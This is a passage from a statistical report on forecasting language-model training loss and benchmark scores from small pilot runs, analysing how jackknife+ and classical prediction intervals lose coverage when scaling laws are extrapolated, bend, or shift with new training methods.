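No other way of calculating the interval can restore the guarantee. Suppose two scaling curves are identical up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, the size of the largest pilot run, but have losses of 2.1 and 2.6 at the target. For simplicity, assume there is no training noise at the target. The pilot results have the same distribution under both curves, so any interval calculated from them does too. If the method guarantees 90% coverage whatever the curve, the interval must contain 2.1 with probability at least 90%, and likewise 2.6. It therefore contains both with probability at least 80%, and is then at least 0.5 wide. The curves could be any distance apart at the target, so no finite width is enough to guarantee coverage.

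Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a stronger result that holds even inside the range of the training runs. It applies to any method that guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at each individual input, for every possible distribution of the data. If the inputs vary continuously, then at every input such a method must give an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof changes the distribution of runs in a way that the pilot data are unlikely to reveal. For any budget x and any result y, it makes one run in a million have exactly this budget and this result. The original distribution gave that exact budget probability zero, so every run with budget x now gives y. To guarantee 90% coverage at x, the method must include y in its interval there at least 90% of the time. But the chance that nine pilot runs include an altered one is below 1 in 100,000. The pilot data almost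 always look as they did before the change, so the method must include y almost as often under the original distribution. The same argument applies to every possible y, so no finite range of results is wide enough.

A slightly weaker guarantee doesn't help much. Barber and colleagues considered guaranteeing 1 − α coverage within every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Any interval with marginal coverage of 1 − αδ meets this guarantee. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that is a 99% interval, which by the rank rule takes at least 99 runs. They prove that no method valid for all distributions can give substantially narrower intervals on average.

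Within the range of the training runs, a developer can dismiss a sudden spike at one budget by assuming that the curve is smooth, and the neighbouring runs then limit how far it can stray. Beyond the largest run, there are neighbours on only one side, so the forecast depends more on this assumption. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) measures this dependence for a class of functions by taking pairs that agree everywhere within the range of the data and calculating how far apart they can be at a distance δ beyond it. The maximum gap is 0 for straight lines, 2Lδ for functions whose slope never exceeds L in either direction, and infinite for functions required only to always rise or always fall.

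In the nine-run example, these classes give very different ranges for the loss at 10²² FLOPs, even if training noise is ignored. The fitted loss at the largest pilot run, 10²⁰ FLOPs, is 2.67. If the developer assumes only that loss falls with compute, the target's loss could be anywhere from 0 to 2.67. If they also assume that the log of the loss never falls more than twice as fast as the fitted line, the range narrows to between 1.69 and 2.67. The jackknife+ interval, 2.09 to 2.16, is about a fourteenth as wide, but that precision depends on the assumption that the fitted line continues.

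Shen and Meinshausen found one case in which data provide information about a curve beyond their own range. If the noise acts on the input before the curve is applied, some observations reflect the curve slightly past the last input, and a curve that always rises or always falls can be recovered there. This doesn't work if noise is added to the outcome, as in the usual scaling-law fit. Even if it did work, it would help the pilot series little, because the scatter around the fitted line corresponds to varying the compute by only about 12%, while the target uses a hundred times the compute of the largest run.

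With strong enough assumptions, a finite interval is possible at any distance beyond the largest training run. Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) note that the textbook least-squares interval has exactly the stated coverage at any fixed input if the true relation is linear and the outcomes scatter around it normally with constant variance. Under these assumptions, the pilot budgets needn't be a random sample, and the target budget can be any size.

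## How well does the interval cover if the scaling law is exactly a straight line?

The classical least-squares interval assumes that the log of the loss is exactly a straight line in log compute, and that the runs scatter around it with independent normal noise of the same standard deviation σ. When these assumptions hold, extrapolation is as safe as it can be, because the only unknowns are σ and the line's two coefficients. Even then, the jackknife+ interval is too narrow for a distant target.

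### The classical prediction interval

The forecast misses the target's result for two reasons. The target run has its own noise ε₀, and the noise in the pilot runs has tilted and shifted the fitted line. Since the forecast is a weighted sum of the pilot results, the line's error at the target is Σh₀ᵢεᵢ, with the forecast weights h₀ᵢ from the leave-one-out formulas. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the same weights to trace how an error in one measured loss carries over to an extrapolated one. The noise terms are independent, so their variances add up:

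Var(y₀ − f(x₀)) = σ²(1 + h₀₀), where h₀₀ = z₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹z₀ = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S.

The 1 stands for the target's own noise and h₀₀ for the error of the line. The usual estimate of σ² is s², the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2, and the interval is

f(x₀) ± t·s·√(1 + h₀₀).

Here t is a quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 1.895 for nine runs and 90% coverage. The coverage is exact because the residuals and the fitted line are independent. Both are linear combinations of the same normal errors, so they are jointly normal, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated, as these are, must be independent. The forecast error divided by s√(1 + h₀₀) therefore follows the t distribution, no matter how few runs there are or how far away the target is.

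The t quantile matters for a short series. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) gives the interval "usually used in practice" with the normal quantile, 1.645, instead. With nine runs, that would lower the coverage from 90% to about 86%.

In the nine-run example, s is 2.39 thousandths of a base-10 log unit, or about 0.55% of the loss. The classical 90% interval is ±4.77 thousandths at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, ±8.49 at 10²² and ±14.82 at 10²⁵. At 10²² FLOPs, the interval covers losses from 2.08 to 2.17.

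Dropping the 1 under the square root gives a confidence band for the line itself, the kind of band that Zhao and Ren draw. In the middle of the pilot runs, the band is ±1.51, less than a third as wide as the prediction interval. It widens to ±7.18 at 10²² and ±14.11 at 10²⁵, where it is almost as wide as the prediction interval. Uncertainty about the line accounts for more of the forecast error's variance farther from the data, rising from 10% at 10¹⁹ to 72% at 10²² and 91% at 10²⁵.

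### Why the jackknife+ interval is too narrow far out

The jackknife+ does respond to uncertainty about the line, since it uses the forecasts of the leave-one-out fits. But it responds too weakly. To see this, let d be the target's distance from the mean of the pilot runs, in units of their spread √(S/n), and let vᵢ be run i's own distance in the same units. Then

h₀ᵢ = (1 + d·vᵢ)/n and h₀₀ = (1 + d²)/n.

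Leaving out run i moves the forecast by h₀ᵢrᵢ. Since vᵢ is around 1 in size and the leave-one-out residual rᵢ is about σ in size, the forecast typically moves by about σd/n. The standard error of the line at the target is σ√h₀₀, or about σd/√n, which is √n times larger than the typical move.

The factor arises because every pilot run contributes to the line's error. The n contributions are independent, each of size σd/n, and their signs are random, so they add up to about √n times one of them. Each leave-one-out fit shows the effect of removing a single run. The jackknife+ takes the most extreme of these fits, each with its residual, but does not add the effects together.

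In the example, leaving out one point moves the line at 10²² by at most 2.93 thousandths, while the line's estimated standard error there is 3.79 thousandths. The leave-one-out fits are still enough to estimate that standard error. The jackknife formula that physicists use for fitted exponents gives 4.89 thousandths. *Benign overfitting beyond prediction* computes the same kind of estimate from the shortcut residuals.

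The problem hardly arises for a target among the pilot runs, because the leave-one-out residuals already include the line's error there. The average of d² over the pilot runs is 1 by definition, so the residuals reflect a line variance of about 2σ²/n. For a target at 10²², d is 4.65 and the line variance is 22.6σ²/n.

*Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables* (Steinberger and Leeb, 2016) proves that leave-one-out intervals reach the right coverage in large samples without assuming normal noise. The theorem assumes that the target's inputs come from the same distribution as the data. If the number of coefficients is small compared with the number of data points n, the error in the fitted line becomes negligible and the interval's width eventually depends only on the noise. For a target at distance d, that error becomes negligible only once n is much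 larger than d².

The size of the shortfall therefore depends on d²/n. With many runs, removing any one run barely changes the forecast, so the jackknife and the jackknife+ give nearly the same interval, which at the 90% level is about ±1.645σ. But the forecast error has a standard deviation of about σ√(1 + d²/n), so coverage is 88% if d²/n is 0.1, 76% if it is 1, and 38% if it is 10.

This is consistent with Amann and colleagues' result that the two methods become equivalent when the fit is stable. They also prove that the intervals have the right coverage, assuming, as Steinberger and Leeb do, that the target comes from the same distribution as the data.

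### Coverage for the nine runs

Because the residuals are independent of the fitted line, each interval's coverage is also easy to calculate. Relative to the forecast, the ends of all three intervals depend only on the residuals. The forecast error has the same normal distribution whatever the residuals are, with standard deviation σ√(1 + h₀₀). For given residuals, the coverage is the share of that distribution between the interval's two ends.

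The table shows this report's own calculations for the nine-run example. They take the residuals as given and set σ equal to s, which is 2.39 thousandths. Standard deviations and half-widths are in thousandths.

| Target (FLOPs) | Standard deviation of the forecast error | Jackknife coverage | Jackknife+ coverage | Classical half-width | Classical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.52 | 89% | 89% | 4.77 | 94% |
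| 10²² | 4.48 | 64% | 85% | 8.49 | 94% |
| 10²⁵ | 7.82 | 40% | 75% | 14.82 | 94% |

As the target moves farther out, the jackknife's coverage falls quickly toward zero because its width stays the same while the forecast error grows. The jackknife+ loses coverage more slowly and levels off at about 51%, because its width eventually grows in proportion to the distance.

The jackknife+ has higher coverage here than the large-sample formula implies. At 10²², where d²/n is 2.4, the formula gives 63%. With nine runs, √n is only 3, so the effect of a single run is not far from the combined effect of all of them, and taking the most extreme values makes up part of the difference. This advantage shrinks as n grows.

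The classical interval covers 94% here instead of 90% because the calculation assumes that s equals σ. With nine runs, s is less than 56% of σ in one data set out of twenty, and the t quantile makes the interval wide enough to allow for such variation. Averaged over data sets, the classical interval covers exactly 90%.

A fairer comparison would average the coverage of the other two intervals in the same way. This is possible for the example's pattern of residuals because, under normal noise, the residuals' relative sizes are independent of their overall size. Averaging over the overall size replaces the normal distribution in the calculation with the t distribution. The jackknife+ then covers 84% at 10¹⁹, 81% at 10²² and 71% at 10²⁵, while the jackknife covers 85%, 61% and 38%.

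These coverage figures are somewhat low because every run in the example lies fairly close to the line. The largest leave-one-out residual is only 1.7 times s, while a value closer to 2 would be typical for nine runs. Most data sets would give wider leave-one-out intervals with higher coverage, but coverage would still fall as the extrapolation distance grows.

### More runs, or runs farther apart

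For a fixed target, adding runs solves the problem because d²/n goes to zero, but it takes many runs. With runs spaced evenly between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, bringing d²/n down to 0.1 requires about 270 runs for a target at 10²² FLOPs and about 1,080 for a target at 10²⁵. A developer with enough compute for this would do better to train some larger models.

Spreading the runs out helps more. If half of them used 10¹⁸ FLOPs and half 10²⁰, d² would be 9 for a target at 10²², and 90 runs would be enough. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few well-separated scales over many nearby ones, and in one experiment they fitted laws to models of only two sizes, 4 and 34 million parameters. Wide separation makes the fitted line more precise, but having only two levels is bad for leave-one-out intervals, because a slope can't be fitted once one level is left out. The classical interval needs only the two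 levels required to fit a line, though two levels aren't enough to detect a bend.

Lourie and colleagues also show how much sampling error alone can affect extrapolation. They fitted scaling laws to independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of four model sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but separated farther out. A straight-line fit would be more certain, because their law also had to estimate the irreducible loss, and that estimate varied greatly between samples.

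### What the classical interval needs

The classical interval's exact coverage relies on normal noise with equal variance, but the jackknife+ needs neither condition if the pilot runs and the target are exchangeable. Barber and colleagues point out that their stability theorem doesn't require equal variance either, whereas earlier large-sample results on the jackknife assumed that the noise is independent of the inputs. This is a good reason to prefer the jackknife+ for a target inside the fitted range, where its interval is almost no wider than the classical one.

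At the 90% level, the classical interval's coverage depends little on whether the noise is normal. With enough runs to estimate the line precisely, the interval is ±1.645σ. It would cover 90% of new runs if the noise had a Laplace distribution, which has much heavier tails than the normal, and 95% if the noise were uniform. Non-normal noise can matter more at higher nominal levels. At 99%, Laplace noise would reduce coverage to 97.4%. Far beyond the pilot runs, the shape of the target run's own noise matters even less, because most of the forecast error is a weighted sum of several runs' errors, which tends to be closer to normal than any one of them.

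Noise from hyperparameter tuning is harder to handle because it only raises the loss. Developers often try several settings at each scale and keep the best run. Lourie and colleagues show that, without other noise, the gap between the best of many random trials and the best achievable loss approximately follows a Weibull distribution. Its shape depends on the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. If that number is two, the gap is exponentially distributed. A classical 90% interval from many runs would then cover about 93% of new runs, but the losses it missed would all be above it.

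*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) includes a rare test of classical intervals on scaling-law fits. The team fitted log-log regressions for the best learning rate and batch size to models with up to 983 million parameters, then calculated 95% prediction intervals for a model with 1.7 billion. They trained the larger model on a range of data budgets and smoothed its losses as they had for the smaller models. The best settings were all inside the intervals.

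That is encouraging but weak evidence. The extrapolation in model size was only by a factor of 1.7. The results were also not independent, because the runs at different data budgets for each model branched off shared training runs. Ajroldi and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals leave out the uncertainty from smoothing.

### Noise that changes with scale

Equal noise is the assumption most likely to fail, and the available evidence suggests larger runs are less noisy. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) trained small models with seven random seeds each and found that the standard deviation between seeds fell steadily as the loss fell. For its main data set, it used a standard deviation of 0.05 for losses above 7 and 0.002 for losses below 3. Relative to the loss, the standard deviation dropped from about 0.7% to 0.07%.

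Ajroldi and colleagues measured a similar seed effect of 0.0027 for a 50-million-parameter model, but only at that size. The effect was up to three times as large with higher learning rates or smaller batches, so noise can also change along a series when the training settings change.

By the 2024 paper's rule, seed noise would be below 0.1% of the loss in all nine runs of the example, so most of the 0.55% scatter would have to come from something else, such as imperfect tuning. Tuning error also depends on scale. In Lourie and colleagues' random search, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With the same number of trials at each scale, small models end up farther from their best loss. If this gap shrinks steadily as compute grows, the fitted line is too steep and the forecast too low,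 and the error isn't visible in the residuals.

Suppose the noise in the example averages zero but its standard deviation halves with every tenfold increase in compute, so that it is four times as large at 10¹⁸ FLOPs as at 10²⁰. With s at its typical value, the classical interval covers a new run at 10¹⁸ only about 76% of the time and a new run at 10²⁰ almost always. The jackknife+ interval has much the same problem, because its width changes little within the range. Its guarantee applies only to average coverage over the range.

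At 10²², the classical interval is about 21% wider than it should be. Its allowance for the line's error is about right, but it also includes an allowance for noise in the target that such a large run would barely have. If the noise instead doubled with every tenfold increase, the interval would be about a quarter of the necessary width and cover less than 40% of the time, mainly because the target would have eight times the noise of the middle pilot run. The jackknife+ interval is likewise too wide in the first case and too narrow in the second, because its residuals also come only from the pilot runs.

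If the developer knows how the noise changes, weighted least squares with a matching term for the target's noise makes the classical interval exact again. *CLAPS* (2025) builds a similar correction into split conformal prediction. It divides each held-out error by

√(noise variance at x + variance of the weighted fit at x),

takes the usual ranked quantile, and multiplies it by the same expression at the new point.

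The same idea works with leave-one-out residuals. If the noise is the same at every scale, the standard deviation of rᵢ is σ/√(1 − hᵢᵢ), so we can multiply each residual by √(1 − hᵢᵢ), take the largest of the nine, and multiply that by √(1 + h₀₀). In the example, this gives ±6.54 at 10²². On the same basis as the table, the interval covers 86% at every distance, because its width grows at the same rate as the forecast error. The method doesn't need a t quantile, but it still needs the right noise level at the target. If noise changes with scale, the developer has to extrapolate that level too, and nine runs with one seed each give very little information about it.

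## What happens to the interval if the scaling law bends?

Suppose the true law has a floor that the developer doesn't know about:

L = 1.7 + 1.3·(C/10¹⁹)^(−0.1).

The loss is 3.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and can never fall below 1.7. The developer trains nine evenly spaced pilot runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, as in the nine-run example, and fits a straight line to log₁₀L. To isolate the effect of the floor, assume at first that the runs have no noise. The line then passes within 0.0017 of every run in log₁₀L, or 0.4% of the loss, so the fit would look perfect on a plot. At 10²² FLOPs, the line predicts a loss of 2.23, but the true loss is 2.35. The error is 0.023 in log₁₀L, over three times the half-width of the jackknife+ interval in the nine-run example.

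Because loss falls slowly with compute, a 5% error in the loss means a large error in compute. The true curve doesn't reach 2.23 until about 8 × 10²² FLOPs, so the forecast understates the compute needed for that loss by a factor of eight. From about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs on, the line predicts losses below 1.7, which no model can reach.

On log-log axes, a power law with a positive floor flattens as compute grows, so a straight line fitted to the pilot runs always ends up too low at large enough compute.

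### Why leaving out runs doesn't reveal the bend

Within the pilot range, the log loss is close to a straight line plus c·u², where u counts steps from the middle run and c is about 0.00018. The fitted line includes the average of this extra term, which leaves an error of c(u² − 20/3). At the largest run, where u = 4, the error is 9.3c, and dividing by one minus the leverage gives a leave-one-out residual of 15c. At 10²² FLOPs, where u = 12, the forecast error is 137c. Both are proportional to c, so the forecast error is about nine times the largest leave-one-out residual however strong the bend is.

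The jackknife+ also accounts for how much the forecast moves when a run is left out, but this brings the upper end of the interval only to 25c at 10²². Without noise, the interval reaches the true loss only for targets up to one step beyond the largest run, or 1.78 times its compute. Leaving out the smallest run tests how well a line through the other eight predicts one step below them. A parabola bends equally in both directions, so the line's error is the same one step above them. No leave-one-out test extrapolates farther than one step.

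Leaving out the largest run moves the forecast even farther below the true loss. That run lies above the fitted line because the true curve is flattening, so the line fitted without it is steeper.

Noise widens the interval but also hides the bend. The table below shows the results when the scatter from the nine-run example is added to the true curve. Errors and intervals are in thousandths of a base-10 log unit, relative to the line's forecast.

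| Target (FLOPs) | Line's forecast | True loss | True loss relative to the forecast | 90% jackknife+ interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.46 | 2.52 | +9.9 | −9.6 to +8.3 |
| 10²² | 2.23 | 2.35 | +23.1 | −11.2 to +9.9 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.65 | 2.03 | +88.6 | −15.8 to +14.6 |

The interval already misses the true loss at ten times the compute of the largest pilot run. As compute increases from 10²² to 10²⁵, the error nearly quadruples, while the interval becomes only about 1.4 times as wide.

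A developer could look for the bend directly. Zhao and Ren suggest checking the residuals for trends before using a fit to allocate a larger budget, and here the bend makes the residuals positive at both ends of the series and negative in the middle. But with as much noise as in the nine-run example, a standard 5% significance test for curvature would detect this bend in only about one series in five. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 60 runs over the same range. Spreading the nine runs over four orders of magnitude instead of two would be more effective, because the bend at the ends would be about four times as large.

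Choosing the formula by leave-one-out error doesn't solve the problem either. For the noisy series in the table, the sum of squared leave-one-out residuals (PRESS) is 110.8 for the straight line and 112.1 for a line with an added squared term. A developer who chose the formula with the lower PRESS would keep the straight line, even though its forecast at 10²² is 23.1 thousandths too low and the curve's is only 5.6 thousandths too high.

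Fitting the floor as a third parameter removes this bias, but nine runs give only a rough estimate of the floor. The standard error of the measured curvature is about three quarters of the curvature itself. Moving the curvature one standard error either way gives floors between roughly 0.7 and 2.1, and forecasts between 2.26 and 2.43 at 10²². Actually refitting the curve without each run in turn would capture some of this uncertainty, which the straight line leaves out entirely.

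### Other ways for a curve to bend

A floor is the best-known cause of a bend, but not the only one. Zhao and Ren describe the power law as the middle part of a longer curve. The curve starts with a plateau, where the model has learned too little to do better than guessing, and ends at the floor. If the smallest pilot runs are still near the plateau, the curve gets steeper at first, so the fitted line is too shallow and its forecast may be too high instead of too low.

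Running out of new text can also change the curve. Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on repeated or paraphrased text and measured how much new text would give the same benefit as the extra tokens. This benefit levelled off, sooner for larger models. By their fitted formula, if a model with 600 million parameters has a data set of 20 tokens per parameter, repeating it any number of times helps at most as much as adding about four new data sets of the same size. Extending the formula to 7 billion parameters lowers this limit to about 1.5.

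Pilot runs that train on each token only once contain no information about this effect. If the target run has to repeat its data, the developer is therefore extrapolating to conditions that no pilot run has tested, even if the scaling law for new text is exactly right.

### How well loss forecasts have held up

Real loss laws have often extrapolated much better than the straight line in the example. The law in *Predict before you train* forecasts the loss of models that classify jets, the sprays of particles in collider experiments. Its forecasts for the five test models, trained with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

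This is good evidence because the test runs came after the fit and under somewhat different conditions. The pilot runs made less than one pass over the data, while the test runs made about 2.8 passes. But the loss fell by only 3.5% from the smallest test model to the largest, so the worst error was about a fifth of that improvement.

The forecasts were accurate even though any floor between 0 and about 0.2 fit the pilot runs almost equally well. A floor bends the curve less when it is a smaller share of the loss. Even a floor of 0.2 would be only about a quarter of the loss at the test models, whereas the floor in the example is more than half the loss at the middle pilot run. The same uncertainty about the floor would matter more in a longer extrapolation.

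For language models, *Skaling* compared several formulas on a public collection of training runs called Farseer. The team grouped the runs by their ratio of training tokens to parameters and held out the eight runs with the most compute at each of 14 ratios, 112 in all. Their own law adds an exponent k to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With k = 1, it is the Chinchilla law. Its average error on the 112 runs was 0.60%, compared with 2.34% for the Chinchilla law. A separate power law in compute with a floor, fitted at each ratio, had an average error of 0.99%. This is the one-dimensional law that a developer with a simple pilot series would use, and near the compute-optimal ratios it was slightly more accurate than the new formula.

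The team also tested the laws on a few runs well beyond the fitted range in both model size and data, for Farseer and for SK-Grid, a set of their own runs. The table gives average errors.

| Data | Law | Error inside the fitted range | Error far outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Chinchilla | 0.77% | 2.46% |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.41% | 2.31% |
| SK-Grid | Chinchilla | 0.81% | 5.17% |
| SK-Grid | Skaling | 0.33% | 0.70% |

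On SK-Grid, the Chinchilla law explained 99.2% of the variance in held-out losses inside the range, but its predictions for the three large runs were off by 5.17% on average. The better formula did not always help much. On Farseer, its error outside the range was nearly six times its error inside, and only slightly lower than the Chinchilla law's.

Refits of a scaling law can agree closely on a forecast that is badly wrong, and a jackknife+ interval is narrow partly because the refits agree. The team fitted each law five times, each time to a different part of the data. The Chinchilla law's error on SK-Grid was 5.17%, with a standard deviation of only 0.28 percentage points across these fits. When the team fitted the law only to the runs that used the least compute, its error rose to 14.63%, with a standard deviation of only 0.39 points.

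### Different curves that fit equally well

The two formulas in *Skaling* also give different floors. On Farseer, the floor is 0.45 in the Chinchilla fit and 0.03 in the Skaling fit. On SK-Grid, the values are 1.75 and 1.14. The team doesn't interpret the 0.03 as evidence that language has almost no irreducible loss. A lower k makes the reducible part of the loss decay more slowly at large scale, so the Skaling formula can use k to fit flattening that the Chinchilla formula can fit only with a higher floor. None of the team's runs was large enough to separate the two explanations.

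The same ambiguity exists within a single formula. As the first section described, Mlodozeniec and Frei found Chinchilla-type fits that were equally good but gave very different forecasts. Part of the disagreement came from imperfect optimisation. Using a search that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one, they found that the standard fits exceeded the minimum fitting loss by between 2% and 180%. More starting points didn't always help. On the runs from Meta's Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than a grid of 3,125.

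The rest of the disagreement would remain even with perfect optimisation. In their synthetic example, both curves were within 1% of the best possible fitting loss, so better optimisation could hardly have helped to choose between them. For the real data, proving the exact range of forecasts at such small tolerances would have taken more computation than they had, so they searched for the extreme curves with a local method. The true ranges may therefore be even wider.

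When several curves fit the runs equally well, leaving out one run can make the optimiser jump to a very different curve, which widens the jackknife+ interval. The extra width is a useful warning, though it may reflect the optimiser more than the data. In other cases, every refit starts from the same grid and ends near the same curve, so the interval is narrow and doesn't account for the other curves that fit equally well.

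Mlodozeniec and Frei also point out that each loss in their data came from one run with one random seed. They treat those losses as fixed, so their ranges leave out training noise. A jackknife+ interval includes some of this noise, but it uses only one fitted curve for each omitted run. Neither method accounts for the possibility that the true curve has a different form from the fitted one.

### Are the published successes a fair sample?

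Published forecasts probably underrepresent misses, because a team whose forecast is off by 10% has less reason to write a paper about it and may simply change the formula and fit it again. *Predict before you train* reports that earlier studies in particle physics had fitted scaling laws to all of their runs after the fact, and that none had forecast the results of models left out of the fit. Those studies therefore add no tested forecasts to the record, whether or not their laws extrapolate well.

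Marin's forecast for Delphi is less open to this objection because the team registered it before the large run finished, which would have made a failure hard to hide. Still, FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of a Delphi model card, notes that the recipe is meant for compute-optimal training. The forecast's 0.2% error comes from a controlled series in which the large model followed the same recipe as the small ones, so it is weaker evidence for a developer who wants to train a smaller model for much longer.

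The comparison in *Skaling* has a different weakness. All the Farseer runs were finished before the team proposed its formula, and the team based its case for the extra exponent on an analysis of the same runs. The 112 held-out losses weren't used to fit the law, but they may still have influenced its form. The team's own SK-Grid runs are a useful second check, although only three were far outside the fitted range.

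Counting successful runs also overstates the evidence. The five test models in *Predict before you train* share a fitted law, a data set and a training recipe. If that law had been slightly too steep, all five forecasts would have been less accurate, so they are closer to one successful forecast than to five independent ones. The same is true of the 112 Farseer runs.

The record shows that errors below 1% are possible at a hundred times the largest pilot run's compute, but not how often a developer should expect them. Estimating that frequency would require forecasts that teams registered in advance for many different training recipes, including those that failed.

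### Forecasting a score instead of a loss

A developer may care less about the loss than about what the model can do, such as the share of programming problems it solves. Such a score has to stay between 0 and 100%, but a straight line can go outside that range. If accuracy is 30% at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 60% at 10²⁰, a straight line in log compute gives 90% at 10²² and 120% at 10²⁴.

The usual remedy is the logit transform, which replaces a score p by

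logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

This maps scores between 0 and 1 to the whole number line. A straight line through the logits of the same two scores gives 84% at 10²² and 95% at 10²⁴. The jackknife+ works on this scale without change. The developer calculates the interval in logits and converts its ends back to scores, which doesn't change its coverage.

The logit has its own problems when scores are near 0 or 1. If a benchmark has m independent questions, the sampling variance of the logit is about 1/(m·p(1 − p)), where p is the score. With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.20 at a score of 50% and 0.46 at a score of 5%. The weakest pilot runs can therefore have the largest residuals just because their scores are close to 0. A run with no correct answers has a logit of minus infinity, which no line can fit.

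The limits may also be unknown. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores 25%, and the developer can rescale the score to allow for that. But if 5% of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model will score about 95%. A logit line that assumes a limit of 100% will predict scores that are too high near the top, just as a line that ignores the floor of the loss predicts losses that are too low.

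Scores can also rise suddenly even when the underlying ability improves smoothly. Zhao and Ren note that a nonlinear scoring rule can make an ability look emergent, as if it appeared abruptly at a certain scale. Suppose each problem has 20 steps, a model has to get every step right, and errors at different steps are independent. If the model's accuracy on a single step is q, it solves a fraction q²⁰ of the problems.

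| Training compute (FLOPs) | Accuracy per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10²⁰ | 70% | 0.08% |
| 10²² | 80% | 1.2% |
| 10²⁴ | 90% | 12% |

On a test with 100 such problems, nine pilot runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs would most likely all score zero. A straight line fitted to those scores is zero everywhere, and so is every leave-one-out residual. The 90% jackknife+ interval for a run at 10²⁴ FLOPs would therefore contain only 0%. The developer could see the trend by measuring the accuracy of single steps, but would have to know that this accuracy limits the score.

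### From loss to score

Many forecasts first predict loss from compute, then predict score from loss. The loss changes smoothly even when the score is still zero, so the first step can use all the pilot runs. The second step needs models good enough to have informative scores.

*Predict before you train* tested the link between loss and score on 141 models, each fine-tuned five times on two jet-classification tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss also had lower loss after fine-tuning and rejected more background jets. The five large models that weren't used to fit the scaling law followed the same trend. But the models all belonged to one family, and the team cautions that loss alone may not predict performance on other physics questions.

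Errors in the first step can grow in the second. Suppose the score depends on the loss as

p = 1/(1 + e^(8(L − 2.3))).

The largest pilot run in the floor example, with a loss of 2.73, would then score 3%. At 10²² FLOPs, the straight line's forecast of 2.23 corresponds to a score of 64%, but the true loss of 2.35 corresponds to 40%. A 5% error in the loss has become an error of 24 percentage points in the score. The jackknife+ interval from the noisy series converts to a range of 54% to 73%, which still misses the true score. It would miss even if the second curve were known exactly, and in practice that curve has errors too.

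Such forecasts often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. The percentage depends on which benchmarks one counts, and a developer can choose ones with many questions and gradual scoring. A developer can also fit the score directly to training compute, which leaves only one curve that could be wrong and can be more accurate than the two-step route.

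Training after the pretraining stage further weakens the link between loss and capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to do things like write code and solve science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. No interval around the loss could have covered it, because the loss barely changed.

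### When the training method changes

The scaling law itself shifts when developers improve their data or methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by training models with the published recipes and public data sets of different years. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different data sets aren't comparable. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, switching from 2019 to 2025 data improved performance as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching model recipes improved it as much as using 3.7 times the compute. A law fitted to models trained with the 2019 recipe and data would greatly underestimate the performance of a 2025 model of the same size.

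The opposite error is likely when someone fits a law to models from different years or developers. Suppose each new model uses ten times the compute of the one before, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective. If loss is proportional to effective compute to the power −0.05, the models form an exact line on a log-log plot, with an apparent exponent of −0.074 in raw compute. For a run with a hundred times more compute and the same methods, this line predicts a loss about 10% too low. Every leave-one-out residual is zero, so the jackknife+ interval has zero width and misses the true loss.

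This mixing of compute and methods is a serious problem for the largest models. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders also have to guess the compute of most commercial models. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, so a fit to these estimates would also have errors in its compute values. One way to combine models from different developers is to assume that the developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Each developer then gets its own line, but a new method can still move that line.

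Trends over time can break for the same reason. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Leave-one-out residuals from the earlier models would not have shown that the trend was about to change, because the earlier trend really was slow.

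Capability scores had a similar break. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's models improved along a straight line on a capability index until Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored well above that line. The acceleration depends heavily on where one places the break. The growth rate rises by a factor of 1.86 with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 with a break one model later, at Opus 4.6.

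Both series show how a forecast from past models can fail when companies change how they build models. They don't show that a scaling law bent, because they are plotted against time instead of compute. A developer could have caused the same acceleration by spending more on training while the law stayed the same.

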